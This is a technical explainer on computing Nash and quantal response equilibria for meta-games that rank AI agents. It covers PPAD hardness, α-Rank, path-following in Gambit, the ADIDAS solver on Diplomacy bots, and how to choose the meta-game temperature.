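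Theorists describe the difficulty using a class of search problems called PPAD. The class is defined by a problem on an enormous network of one-way paths, where each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the path to it may take an exponential number of steps. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in the class, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) recounts how theorists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for four players, then three, and finally two players whose payoffs need not sum to zero.

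Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the computation easier only in some cases. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that in a two-player game with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an ε-equilibrium remains PPAD-hard if ε shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/n. If ε stays constant, an algorithm can find one in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. For games with many players and a short description of the payoffs, *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2014) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a constant ε. All these results concern the worst case and how the work grows with the size of the game, so a particular table of 21 agents may still be easy to solve.

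### Correlated play and evolving populations

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over profiles, each of which assigns an agent to every seat. No player could gain on average by committing to a single agent before a profile is drawn. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming finds a solution even with many players, as long as the table fits in memory. Mammadli and colleagues note that many learning algorithms lead players towards the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which includes every Nash equilibrium.

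The set is usually large. In the conventions game, a coin toss that assigns both players the first agent or both the second qualifies, whatever the coin's bias. An evaluator needs a further rule to pick one solution, and a reason to think the players' choices would be correlated.

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) makes three objections to using Nash equilibrium to evaluate agents: it is hard to compute, it is often not unique, and populations that adapt over time may not converge to it. The method instead gives each seat a population whose members all use the same agent. Occasionally one member tries another agent, and members copy each other, favouring higher payoffs, until the new agent either dies out or takes over its population. The probabilities of these takeovers define a random walk over profiles, and an agent's score is the long-run share of time for which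 populations use it. Since every takeover has some chance of happening, these shares are unique for any given α, the parameter that sets how strongly copying favours higher payoffs.

Computing α-Rank takes time polynomial in the number of profiles, but 21 agents and seven separate populations give 1.8 billion profiles. In the three-agent table, α-Rank at high α agrees with Nash equilibrium because no agent does better against B than B itself does.

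The Nash equilibrium and α-Rank differ when agents form a cycle. Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle in Go, where a version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat one with only a policy network, which beat the older program Zen, which beat the value-network version. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of games, Y beats Z in 70%, and Z beats X in 90%. The Nash equilibrium gives X a 29% share, Y 57% and Z 14%. At high α, α-Rank depends only on which agent wins more often in each pairing, so it gives each agent a third. Z has the highest average score, 0.567 if self-play counts as 0.5, but the smallest share in the Nash equilibrium.

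### What QRE adds

QRE's main computational advantage is at high temperatures τ, where the softmax response is a contraction. If the game has n players and payoffs lie within a range r, each response shrinks the largest difference between any two strategy profiles by a factor of at least 2τ/(r(n − 1)). When this factor exceeds 1, there is exactly one QRE, and repeated softmax responses find it quickly.

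For two players and win rates between 0 and 1, the condition is τ > 0.5. The conventions game shows that this threshold can't be lowered in general. Its only QRE above τ = 0.5 is for both players to choose uniformly at random, but it has three QREs below that value. At τ = 0.2, they give the first agent probabilities of 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993.

For seven players, the general guarantee of a single QRE requires τ > 3. At τ = 3, even an agent that always wins gets only 1.4 times the probability of one that always loses, so the equilibrium hardly separates the agents. Many tables have a single QRE at much lower temperatures, especially if the win rates are close together, but the guarantee doesn't cover those temperatures.

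At low temperatures, QRE loses its computational advantage over Nash equilibrium in the worst case. Regret in a QRE is at most τ ln(m), so a QRE at τ = ε/ln(m) is an ε-equilibrium. Finding a QRE at that temperature is therefore PPAD-hard whenever finding an ε-equilibrium is. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) use the same idea to prove that a related problem is hard, in which one player best-responds and the other responds by softmax. They also call QRE computationally tractable, which is true in general only at high temperatures.

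Two-player zero-sum games are again the exception, because they have exactly one QRE at every positive temperature and simple algorithms converge to it. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum* (2022), three such algorithms solved single turns of two-player Diplomacy, and they did so faster at higher temperatures. Nash equilibria are also tractable in these games, so QRE saves little computation. But QRE selects one mixed strategy even when there are many Nash equilibria.

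In other games, QRE can select among Nash equilibria through the limiting logit equilibrium, but this fails in the exactly balanced conventions game because the QRE path splits at τ = 0.5. If two copies of the first agent earn slightly more than two copies of the second, the split disappears and the path leads to both players choosing the first. The selected equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, so the worst-case hardness results for finding one still apply.

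## Computing the equilibrium

The softmax formula returns a QRE unchanged, so one way to find a QRE is to apply the formula repeatedly until the strategies stop changing. This works for the three-agent table in the previous section, where B beats A in 60% of their games, A beats C in 95% and B beats C in 55%. It fails for many other tables, and the table for a game with seven seats may be too large to fill in.

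### Repeated softmax responses

With λ = 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, and uniform starting play, the expected win rates of A, B and C are 0.617, 0.550 and 0.333, and the softmax response is (0.437, 0.363, 0.199). The response to that mixture is (0.404, 0.404, 0.192), the next is (0.398, 0.402, 0.200), and the one after that is within 0.001 of the fixed point, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Against the fixed point, A and B each win 55% of the time and C wins 30%. The difference of 0.25, multiplied by λ, is ln 2, so the softmax response makes A and B each exactly twice as likely as C, as they are at the fixed point. One list of probabilities is enough for both players because the table is symmetric and they start from the same strategy.

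The iteration settles if each round shrinks the error in the players' probabilities. If the opponent's probabilities are slightly wrong, the expected payoffs are slightly wrong too, and the formula multiplies that error by λ when it turns payoffs into log odds. When λ is small, every round shrinks the error, so the iteration is a contraction. The two-player guarantee from the previous section, τ > 0.5, covers λ below 2. At λ = 2.77 the guarantee no longer applies, but in this table each round near the fixed point still divides the error by about four.

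At large λ the response overshoots. In the cycle of agents from the previous section, where X beats Y in 60% of games, Y beats Z in 70% and Z beats X in 90%, small errors grow from round to round once λ exceeds about 8.2. At λ = 20 the iteration ends up repeating three mixtures: 98% Y, then 85% X, then 99.7% Z. Each is the correct softmax response to the one before, but none is close to the QRE, which is 21.5% X, 57.2% Y and 21.3% Z. Their average, 28% X, 38% Y and 34% Z, isn't close either.

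Damping means moving only part of the way towards the softmax response in each round. If the players move a fifth of the way, the same iteration at λ = 20 spirals into the QRE, and near the end each round removes about 8% of the remaining error. If they move more than about a third of the way, the iteration does not converge. The largest safe step depends on the game and on λ, so an evaluator who guesses the step size has to check that the final strategies satisfy the formula.

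### Magnetic mirror descent

For two-player zero-sum games, there is a rule for choosing the step. Samuel Sokota and colleagues proved it for an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*. In each round, a player chooses the strategy that maximises its expected payoff minus two penalties. One penalty is for moving away from its current strategy, and the other, weighted by τ, is for being far from a fixed strategy called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform play, the update is

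p_new(a) ∝ p(a)^(1−s) × exp(λU(a))^s, with s = ητ/(1 + ητ).

This is a damped softmax response that averages log probabilities instead of probabilities. The step size η determines s, the fraction of the way each round moves. If η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, the distance to the QRE, measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ every round. The same guarantee holds with a non-uniform magnet, but the method then converges to the equilibrium with a reference policy.

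In the X, Y and Z table, subtracting 0.5 from every win rate makes L equal to 0.4. At λ = 20, τ is 0.05, the largest η covered by the guarantee is about 0.31, and s is only 1.5%. The divergence is then guaranteed to fall by a factor of 100 after about 300 rounds. At λ = 100, the same guaranteed reduction takes about 7,400 rounds, which is still quick for a small table. The rule's steps can be smaller than necessary, since a step of 20% worked above, but the rule never needs adjusting by trial and error.

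The same proof covers games with many moves if the players randomise over complete plans. Sokota and colleagues also ran the algorithm separately at each decision point in small poker and dice games. It converged in these games to an agent QRE, the version of QRE that fits a program sampling each move, but they did not prove that it would.

The proof relies on a property called monotonicity, which all two-player zero-sum games have and most other games lack. In the conventions game, where two copies of the same agent earn 1 each and a mismatched pair earns nothing, an iteration that starts at uniform play stays there at every temperature, because both agents have the same expected payoff. If it starts with slightly more probability on one agent and τ is 0.2, it converges to the QRE that favors that agent. Damping prevents overshooting, but it doesn't determine which of several equilibria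 an evaluator should report.

### Following the path from uniform play

Path-following starts from uniform play, the only QRE at λ = 0. The solver then raises λ a little, finds the new QRE close to the old one, and repeats.

Each step has two parts. The predictor uses the slope of the path to guess the next point. At uniform play, an agent's probability changes with λ at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the agent's payoff and the average payoff. For A in the three-agent table this is (0.617 − 0.5)/3, or 0.039, and the rates for B and C are 0.017 and −0.056. The prediction for λ = 1 is therefore (0.372, 0.350, 0.278). The corrector then applies Newton's method to the softmax equations, which moves the guess to the true QRE, (0.367, 0.353, 0.280). Continuing in this way gives the whole path:

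| λ | A | B | C | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.280 | 0.090 |
| 2.77 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.321 | 0.605 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.860 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The ranking changes as λ increases. A leads until λ reaches 2.77, where B overtakes it, and C overtakes A at about λ = 38.5. A leads at first because it does so well against C. As C disappears from the mixture, A falls to last place because it loses to B more often than C does.

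McKelvey and Palfrey computed their original estimates by searching a grid of values of λ. Bland and Turocy note that this method runs into numerical problems when λ is large. In his 2016 notebook, Turocy calls path-following the "right way" to fit a QRE to data and contrasts it with fixed-point iteration.

To find the direction of the path, a path-following solver must calculate how the payoff of every action changes with the probability of every other player's actions. Each of these slopes is an average payoff over all the combinations of actions the remaining players might take. Bland and Turocy report that calculating these payoffs takes up most of the running time in practice. In a meta-game with seven seats and 21 agents, fixing the agents in two seats leaves 21^5, or about 4.1 million, ways to fill the other five. Symmetry reduces this to 53,130.

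### The limiting logit equilibrium

The limiting logit equilibrium (LLE) is the Nash equilibrium at the end of this path. In the LLE of the three-agent table, both players choose B.

Counting equations and unknowns helps explain why almost every game has exactly one LLE. The unknowns in the three-agent table are λ and two of the probabilities, which determine the third. The softmax formula gives two equations, one for the log odds of A against B and one for B against C. Two equations in three unknowns usually have a curve of solutions. By the implicit function theorem, this curve is smooth and has no forks or dead ends as long as the equations remain independent to first order. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that this condition holds for almost all payoffs.

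Uniform play is the only solution at λ = 0, so exactly one curve of QREs starts there. The curve can't stop, fork or return to λ = 0. The probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so λ must increase without limit, and the curve approaches a Nash equilibrium. There may be other curves, but they don't touch this one. According to Bland and Turocy, each connects two further Nash equilibria.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero under any continuous distribution of payoffs. The balanced conventions game, whose path forks, is one such exception. Even if the true game has a tie, the estimated payoffs nearly always differ slightly. This difference removes the fork, so a table of match results will have a single LLE. Sampling error then determines which equilibrium the path leads to, and an evaluator would see this only by resampling the games and following the path again.

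When the payoffs differ clearly, they determine which equilibrium is selected. In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005), Turocy proved that in games with two players and two actions each, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer for a player unsure of what the other will do. In the effort game in the first section, this is the high-effort equilibrium.

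### Turning points

The path has no forks in almost every game, but it may double back, so that λ has to fall for a while before it can rise again. Consider four players who each choose agent P or agent Q. P earns 1 more than Q if all three other players choose P, and 0.14 less than Q otherwise. If every player chooses P with probability p, P's average advantage is p³ − 0.14(1 − p³), and the softmax formula holds when

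λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (1.14p³ − 0.14).

Uniform play gives P a small advantage of 0.0025, so the path sets off towards P:

| Probability of P | λ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.52 | 3.94 | 0.254 |
| 0.54 | 4.06 | 0.246 |
| 0.60 | 3.82 | 0.262 |
| 0.70 | 3.38 | 0.296 |
| 0.84 | 3.10 | 0.323 |
| 0.95 | 3.52 | 0.284 |
| 0.98 | 4.17 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 4.76 | 0.210 |

The probability of P rises along the whole path, but the precision λ rises to 4.06, falls to 3.10 and then rises for good. λ falls while the probability of P is between 0.54 and 0.84. P's advantage grows quickly as more players choose it, and in this range it grows so quickly that players need less precision to sustain a higher probability of P.

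A solver that only lowers τ follows the path down to τ = 0.246, where P has a probability of 0.54. At the next step there is no QRE nearby, and the only one left gives P a probability of about 0.98. The solver may fail to find it, since Newton's method needs a good starting guess. If it succeeds, it has skipped every equilibrium in between. In this game the jump lands further along the same path. With more agents it may land on a different curve, and the solver would then report a Nash equilibrium that isn't the LLE.

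The solver measures progress as distance along the curve of equilibria and treats λ as another unknown. It can then keep following the curve where it bends back and λ decreases.

### What Gambit offers

Gambit, the open-source game-theory package, follows the path in this way. The Gambit Project's *Equilibrium computation* describes the package's solver, logit, as a predictor-corrector method that lengthens its steps when Newton's method converges quickly and shortens them when it converges slowly. According to the Gambit Project's *gambit-logit*, the first step has a default length of 0.03 along the curve, and each later step is at most 10% longer or shorter than the one before. The solver stops when no player's regret exceeds a hundred-millionth of the range of payoffs. This limit applies only to regret, but in Ochs's matching-pennies game the solver's probability for Up is within 0.00000003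 of the exact value, 0.5.

The Gambit Project's *Quantal response equilibria* lists four Python functions:

- logit_solve returns only the approximate Nash equilibrium at the end of the path;
- logit_solve_branch returns every point calculated on the way, 193 of them for Ochs's game;
- logit_solve_lambda returns accurate strategies at values of λ that the user chooses;
- logit_estimate finds the point on the path that best fits observed choices.

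An evaluator who wants the QRE at a particular λ needs the third function, because logit_solve_branch returns values of λ that depend on the step lengths. For games with a tree of moves, all four functions use agent QRE by default.

The current release, 17.0.0-beta.1 (8 September 2026), added a second path-following solver, based on a method by Herings and Peeters, according to the changelog in the Gambit Project's *Install*. The user supplies the players' prior beliefs about each other, and the solver starts from these to find the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure selects. It can show whether an equilibrium depends on the uniform starting point of the logit path, though it doesn't compute QRE itself. The next version, still unreleased, will report any forks in the path that the logit solver meets and how it slightly perturbed the problem to get past them.

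Gambit suits a meta-game whose whole table fits in memory. With seven seats and five agents, the table has 5^7, or 78,125, ordered profiles, which a computer stores easily. In a symmetric game, a path that starts at uniform play gives every player the same strategy as long as the path doesn't fork, so the result is a single mixture of agents instead of a different one for each seat.

Large tables take much longer. Gemp and colleagues tried an older version of Gambit on a four-player game of Colonel Blotto with 66 actions per player, which has 19 million profiles. Only one of its solvers returned an equilibrium within an hour, and that equilibrium gave players different strategies. The logit solver took 101 minutes just to reach τ = 1. One of Gambit's developers estimated that a global Newton method would need 53,000 hours.

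### How ADIDAS works

In 2022, Gemp and colleagues presented ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling), a solver for payoff tables too large to fill in. It is designed to follow the same path while using only a small part of the table at a time.

ADIDAS replaces the softmax equations with a loss. For each player, it takes the most that the player could gain by changing strategy, with the entropy bonus counted as part of the payoff, and it adds these gains up. If x_k is player k's strategy and b_k is its softmax response to the others at temperature τ, the loss equals

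τ Σ_k Σ_a x_k(a) ln(x_k(a)/b_k(a)).

The loss is τ times the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the players' strategies and their softmax responses. It is zero only if every player plays its softmax response, which makes the strategies a QRE. At τ = 0 the loss is the sum of the players' ordinary regrets, so no player's regret can exceed it.

The solver lowers the loss by gradient descent, and each player's gradient has two parts. One part moves probability towards actions that earn more. The other adjusts the player's strategy to reduce the other players' incentive to change theirs. Calculating this second part requires information on how each player's payoffs vary with the actions of each other player.

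The algorithm starts with uniform play and a high temperature, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an action for every player from the current strategies.
2. For each pair of players, look up or simulate the payoffs of all their combinations of actions, with the other players' actions held as drawn.
3. Update a running average of each action's payoff.
4. Use the gradient to move each player's strategy a small step.
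5. If the estimated loss is below a threshold, halve τ.

In a symmetric game with 21 agents, the solver looks up at most 21², or 441, entries per draw. The 21-agent Diplomacy table has 888,030 entries, so the solver can use about 2,000 draws before its lookups equal the number of entries in the table.

### The bias from responding to samples

The running average in step 3 is there because a best response to a sample can be systematically wrong. Gemp and colleagues show this with a player who has three actions and an opponent who chooses Left or Right with equal probability:

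| | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second** | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| **Third** | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first action has the best average payoff, but the best response to a sample of Left is the second action, and to a sample of Right, the third. A solver that responds to one sample at a time therefore never chooses the first action, however many samples it draws. The payoff estimates are unbiased, but picking the largest is a nonlinear operation, so the errors don't cancel.

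A softmax response reduces the bias from responding to single samples. At τ = 1, the response to the true averages gives the first action a probability of 0.45, while the average response to single samples gives it 0.26. At τ = 10, the two probabilities are 0.345 and 0.342. (The paper prints 0.42 instead of 0.342, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The high temperatures at the start of the path therefore leave little bias, but at τ = 10 the response is also close to uniform whatever the payoffs are.

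Averaging payoffs before responding helps at any temperature. If the player averages ten samples and then best-responds, it picks the first action 66% of the time, and with a hundred samples it does so 99.9% of the time. Drawing a new batch of samples every round would take a lot of computation, so ADIDAS keeps old samples in a running average. This adds a small error because the older samples come from earlier strategies, but those strategies differ little from the current one if the steps are small.

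In three- and four-player Colonel Blotto games, the running average clearly lowered the final loss. In the four-player game, Gambit's logit solver reached a loss of 0.066 in 101 minutes, and ADIDAS reached a lower loss in about three minutes. This comparison favours ADIDAS, because Gambit had stopped at τ = 1, far from the end of the path.

Gemp and colleagues also tested regret matching, a simpler method in which players shift probability towards actions they regret not having taken. It needs far fewer payoffs per round. On a six-player test game it diverged while ADIDAS made progress, but on a ten-player game about whether to go to a crowded bar, regret matching found the same equilibrium much sooner. It takes little enough computation to be worth trying first, as long as the evaluator checks the regret of the result.

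### The Diplomacy meta-games

The largest test used 21 bots, which were snapshots from a single training run on the seven-player game Diplomacy. A smaller meta-game used five of these bots.

| | 5 bots | 21 bots |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles, allowing for symmetry | 330 | 888,030 |
| Rounds | under 7,000 | under 100 |
| Draws per round | 50 | 10 |
| Estimated loss | near zero | below 0.03 |

For symmetric games, the published code calculates the loss for a single player, so 0.03 means a player could raise its win rate by at most about three percentage points. This is not a small gain, because the average win rate with seven players is 14.3%. The loss is estimated from the running averages. A second run with longer averages, in which each new sample had a weight of 1/25 instead of 1/10, gave better results.

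In the 21-bot meta-game, bots from later in training received more probability, as one would hope. In the smaller meta-game, bots 10 and 20 swapped ranks after about 2,000 rounds. Gemp and colleagues attribute the swap to the shape of the path, and the three-agent table shows that an exact path can contain one. The ranking from a run that stops early therefore depends on the temperature reached as well as on the noise.

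Lowering the temperature τ in stages reached a lower loss on the 21 bots than any fixed temperature tested. With no entropy bonus, the strategies for the 21 bots changed erratically, and in the five-bot game the solver got stuck in a local minimum with a loss clearly above zero. With τ fixed at 1, the strategies barely moved away from uniform play.

The 21-bot run used about 3.1 million games, from 100 rounds of 10 draws, each with 441 entries and seven games per entry. Filling the table would take 19.7 billion games at the corrected figure of 22,222 games per profile, so the run used less than 0.02% of that number. Gemp and colleagues reported less than 2.5% because they mistakenly used 150 games per profile.

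Even so, most of the saving comes from accepting noisy entries. The run looked up as many as 441,000 entries, about half the table, and played only seven games for each. Playing seven games for every profile would have taken 6.2 million games, just twice as many. An evaluator could fill the whole table with seven-game estimates, follow the path on it exactly, and then play more games for the profiles that turn out to matter. At the start of the path, each expected payoff averages over so many profiles that the noise in any one of them is unimportant. Towards the end, a few profiles may account for most of the probability, so the standard error of a seven-game win rate, about 0.13, matters more.

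For the five bots, filling the table would have been the better choice. The table has 330 entries, one per profile, and estimating each to an accuracy of 0.01 takes 4,700 games, or about 1.6 million games in total. ADIDAS used up to 350,000 draws. If each draw required 25 entries, as the counting method for the 21 bots implies, that makes up to 8.75 million lookups.

Playing the games took most of the computation, while updating the strategies took only one processor. One game of Diplomacy took between three minutes and three hours, and Gemp and colleagues ran games on 1,000 workers in parallel. At three minutes each, 3.1 million games would take the workers more than six days.

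### Why convergence is unproven

The Diplomacy runs used a different kind of entropy, Tsallis entropy, so they don't show that ADIDAS finds the LLE. Under Tsallis entropy, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/τ, with τ between 0 and 1, rather than by a softmax. If two bots win 20% and 10% of their games, the player is twice as likely to choose the first at τ = 1 and four times as likely at τ = 0.5. Even at the highest temperature the equilibrium is generally not uniform play, so the solver follows a different path from the logit one. If the loss reaches zero as τ does, the result is still a Nash equilibrium, but Gemp and colleagues leave open whether it is the LLE.

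Their convergence theorem covers a simpler algorithm that uses the ordinary entropy, the whole table and exact gradients. It repeatedly raises λ by a fixed amount and runs gradient descent until it is close to the new QRE. The proof assumes that the path has no forks or turning points, that the QRE moves by at most σ for each unit of λ, and that gradient descent finds the right QRE from anywhere within a distance r of it. If the solver stops within ε of each QRE, λ can rise by up to (r − ε)/σ at a time and the next QRE will still be within r. (The paper multiplies by σ where it should divide.) None of these constants is known in advance for a real table.

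ADIDAS departs from these conditions in two ways. Its gradients come from samples and remain biased, which Gemp and colleagues say rules out a rigorous proof. It also doubles λ each time it halves τ, so the increases in λ are unbounded.

The loss threshold doesn't prevent the solver from leaving the path. In the four-player game with agents P and Q, suppose the solver has followed the path to a probability of 0.54 for P and then lowers τ to 0.2. The only QRE at that temperature gives P a probability of 0.99. But the softmax response to 0.54 is 0.549, so the loss at 0.54 is only 0.00003 per player, far below the threshold of 0.001 in the 21-bot run. The solver would accept 0.54 as the QRE and halve τ again.

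The final strategies are still useful because an evaluator can check them without relying on the solver. The evaluator plays new games in which one player switches to each agent in turn while the others keep to the reported mixture. This test measures the regret directly and takes only 21 sets of games. It can't show that the mixture is the LLE, since every Nash equilibrium also passes.

### Solvers since 2022

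Later work has more often reused the ADIDAS loss than replaced it. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, minimise the same loss while lowering τ, in a three-player meta-game that rates language models. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a target strategy, which gives an ordinary QRE when the target is uniform. Another language model judged every pair of answers, and the table was small enough to fill in completely, so they did not need the sampling in ADIDAS. They write that important challenges remain in approximating Nash equilibria outside two-player zero-sum games.

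Another option is to calculate the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is convex, so there is only one such equilibrium, and standard optimisation software can find it. This avoids path-following, with its forks, turning points and step sizes. However, the equilibrium no longer describes players who choose their agents independently.

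## Setting the temperature of the meta-game

A solver will return a QRE for any τ the evaluator gives it, and in the three-agent table the choice of τ determines whether A or B comes first. In a meta-game, τ describes how sharply players respond to win rates when they pick an agent. The players might be companies choosing a model to negotiate for them, or entrants in a tournament. Match results don't show how carefully players choose between agents, so the evaluator has to assume a value of τ.

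The agents' sampling temperatures don't determine the temperature of the meta-game. The payoff table already includes the effects of the sampling temperature T, so if an agent plays worse at T = 1 than at T = 0.5, its T = 1 entry has a lower win rate. The meta-game temperature describes how carefully someone chooses between agents, which is separate from how the agents choose their moves. For example, a company may choose with great care between agents that sample at T = 1, or carelessly between agents that never randomise. More accurate match results don't determine the meta-game temperature either. Wellman and colleagues point out that the choice of solution concept is generally independent of where the game model came from.

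An evaluator can match τ to the error in the payoff table, estimate it from how people or organisations choose agents, lower it to zero, or report the whole path. In each case, it helps to express λ as a rate of mistakes. If two agents differ by ten percentage points in expected win rate, a player choosing between them picks the worse one 43% of the time at λ = 2.77, 27% at λ = 10 and 5% at λ = 30.

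### Where A and B change places

Let x_A, x_B and x_C be the shares of players who choose each agent. Compared with B, A wins 0.1 less often against A, 0.1 less often against B and 0.4 more often against C. Its expected payoff minus B's is therefore

−0.1x_A − 0.1x_B + 0.4x_C = 0.5x_C − 0.1,

because x_A + x_B = 1 − x_C. Softmax gives the higher share to the agent with the higher payoff, so A leads as long as C's share is above 0.2.

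C's share starts at a third under uniform play and falls along the path. It reaches 0.2 at the QRE from the previous section, where λ = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 and τ = 0.36. A therefore leads below this λ and B leads above it.

The threshold of 0.2 holds for any mixture of opponents, whether or not softmax produced it, so a player who expects more than a fifth of them to use C should choose A over B. A ranks first when many players choose badly, and B when most have learned to avoid C. Both rankings are correct, but a tournament for beginners and a market of specialists may need different ones.

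Payoff errors blur the crossover because it depends heavily on how often A beats B. If w is that win rate and the other two are exact, A and B have equal shares at

λ = 4 ln(0.2/(0.5 − w)).

The true w is 0.4. After 100 games its standard error is 0.049, and a table that is off by about one standard error would put the crossover at 1.15 (for w = 0.35) or 5.55 (for w = 0.45). If the measured w is 0.5 or more, A leads at every λ, and if it is 0.3 or less, B leads at every positive λ. The next table gives the chance that the measured win rate puts A first:

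| λ | After 100 games between A and B | After 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | over 99% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% |
| 2.77 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | under 1% |

Playing more games narrows the uncertain range, but the order at the crossover stays uncertain however many games are played. With real data, where the true win rates are unknown, an evaluator can estimate these chances by resampling the games.

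### Matching τ to the error in the table

The private shocks that justify the softmax formula give one reason for a positive τ if they represent players' errors in judging the agents. A Gumbel shock with scale τ has a standard deviation of πτ/√6, or about 1.28τ, so errors with standard deviation s correspond to a temperature of about 0.78s.

Setting s = 0.05, roughly the error in an even win rate after 100 games, gives τ = 0.039 and λ of about 26. The QRE at that precision puts 83% of the probability on B. Reaching the crossover at τ = 0.36 would require an error of 0.46, close to the standard deviation of 0.5 for a single game between equal agents. Matching τ to the error would therefore put A first only if the players judged each agent on little more than one game.

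This argument requires each player to have separate errors, as when every company runs its own tests. If all the players read the same published table, they share its errors, and nobody's choice looks random to the others. If the evaluator doubts the table, that is a reason to put an interval around the equilibrium, not to assume that the players choose at random.

Even separate errors don't act exactly like a higher temperature. In the model in Osawa's *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (2026), players know the payoff of every match-up but not what the others are choosing. Each player observes k random opponents, calculates how well each action would do against them, and responds by softmax. Actions whose payoffs vary more from opponent to opponent gain what Osawa calls a variance premium.

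Suppose two agents earn 0 against everyone, while a third earns 1 against half of the opponents and −1 against the other half. All three average 0, so a softmax over the true averages chooses each agent a third of the time at any temperature τ. Now suppose a player sees only the payoffs against one random opponent and responds at τ = 0.5. The player chooses the third agent 79% of the time if it earned 1 and 6% of the time if it earned −1. This averages to 43%, which a softmax over the true averages can't produce at any τ.

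When k is large and payoffs are averages over opponents, as in a meta-game, the premium is equivalent to a payoff bonus of V/(2kτ), where V is the variance, across opponents, of the action's payoff relative to the player's average. In the three-agent table at the crossover, V is 0.012 for A and B and 0.032 for C. With ten observed opponents, C's bonus is only 0.003 wins larger than A's or B's, so the distortion hardly matters. It could matter for an agent that beats some opponents easily and loses badly to others.

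Another argument for a positive τ is that it protects against errors in the payoff table. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that for several kinds of bonus or penalty, including the entropy bonus, the equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium, in which each player assumes the worst payoffs within some set of possibilities.

But the set that corresponds to entropy is very different from a margin of error. If every payoff could be wrong by up to ε, the worst case would subtract ε from all of them, and the players' choices wouldn't change. For the entropy bonus, the set depends on the player's own strategy, and the lowest possible payoff of action a is the table's value plus τ ln(1/p(a)). (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would penalise randomness instead of rewarding it.) A player would have to believe that the less often it chooses an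 agent, the more the table underrates that agent. Sampling error doesn't follow this pattern, so the theorem can't be used to calculate τ from the number of games played.

### The Kiekintveld and Wellman experiment

*Selecting Strategies Using Empirical Game Models* (Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2008) uses simulation to test whether a player with an inaccurate payoff table gains by expecting noisy opponents. The paper also uses the word "meta-game", but for a contest among solution methods. In each round, two players each receive a separate inaccurate copy of a true game's payoffs. A solution method chooses an action for each player from that player's copy, and the players earn the true game's payoffs for those actions.

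The games had two players with four actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. There were 2,500 games in each of three classes: random-payoff, common-interest (both players want the same outcomes) and constant-sum (which work like zero-sum games). Kiekintveld and Wellman made the copies inaccurate in two ways. In some, they added normally distributed noise to every payoff, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. In others, they gave the exact payoffs for some of the 16 combinations of actions and filled in the average, 0.5, for the rest.

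The first comparison was between two simple methods. Naive Nash finds the most stable pair of definite actions in its copy of the game and plays its part of that pair, as if the copy were exact. The other method ignores the opponent's payoffs and best-responds to uniform play. The comparison used the random games with normally distributed noise, excluding the 612 that had no equilibrium in definite actions.

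With no noise, two naive Nash players earned about 0.83 each, and one who switched to the uniform method, which assumes that the opponent chooses completely at random, would have earned about 0.67. Naive Nash's advantage shrank as the noise grew, since players with different noisy copies of the game may aim for different equilibria. Once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.2, the uniform method earned more than working out a precise equilibrium of an inaccurate copy, whichever method the opponent used.

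The noise level of 0.2 comes from simulated games whose payoffs were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. A table of match results rarely has errors that large, because seven games are enough to bring the error in a win rate near one half below 0.2. But if all the win rates in a table lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the corresponding noise level is 0.04, and getting the error below that takes about 160 games per pairing.

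Kiekintveld and Wellman then tested three methods between these extremes. Each predicts how the opponent will play and best-responds to that prediction, with a parameter that sets how broad the prediction is. The logit method uses Gambit to compute a QRE of the player's copy of the game, with λ as the parameter. The second method gives more probability to pairs of actions with low regret, and the third mixes an approximate Nash equilibrium with uniform play.

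For each method and noise level, they tried about 15 parameter settings and looked for the one that, when both players used it, left a player the least to gain by switching to another. As noise increased, the best predictions became broader for every method, every class of game and both kinds of noise. For the logit method, this means a lower λ.

In the final comparison, each method used its best setting for the noise level, and the uniform method was also included. The payoffs came from 12,500 simulated rounds per condition, with five pairs of copies for each game. The logit method was almost always an equilibrium, meaning that if both players used it, neither could gain by switching to another of the tested methods. Often it was the only such method, particularly at moderate noise. At low noise, players who used different methods tended to settle on different equilibria, so a player could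 gain by using the opponent's method, whichever it was. At high noise, all the methods chose almost at random and the differences between them nearly disappeared.

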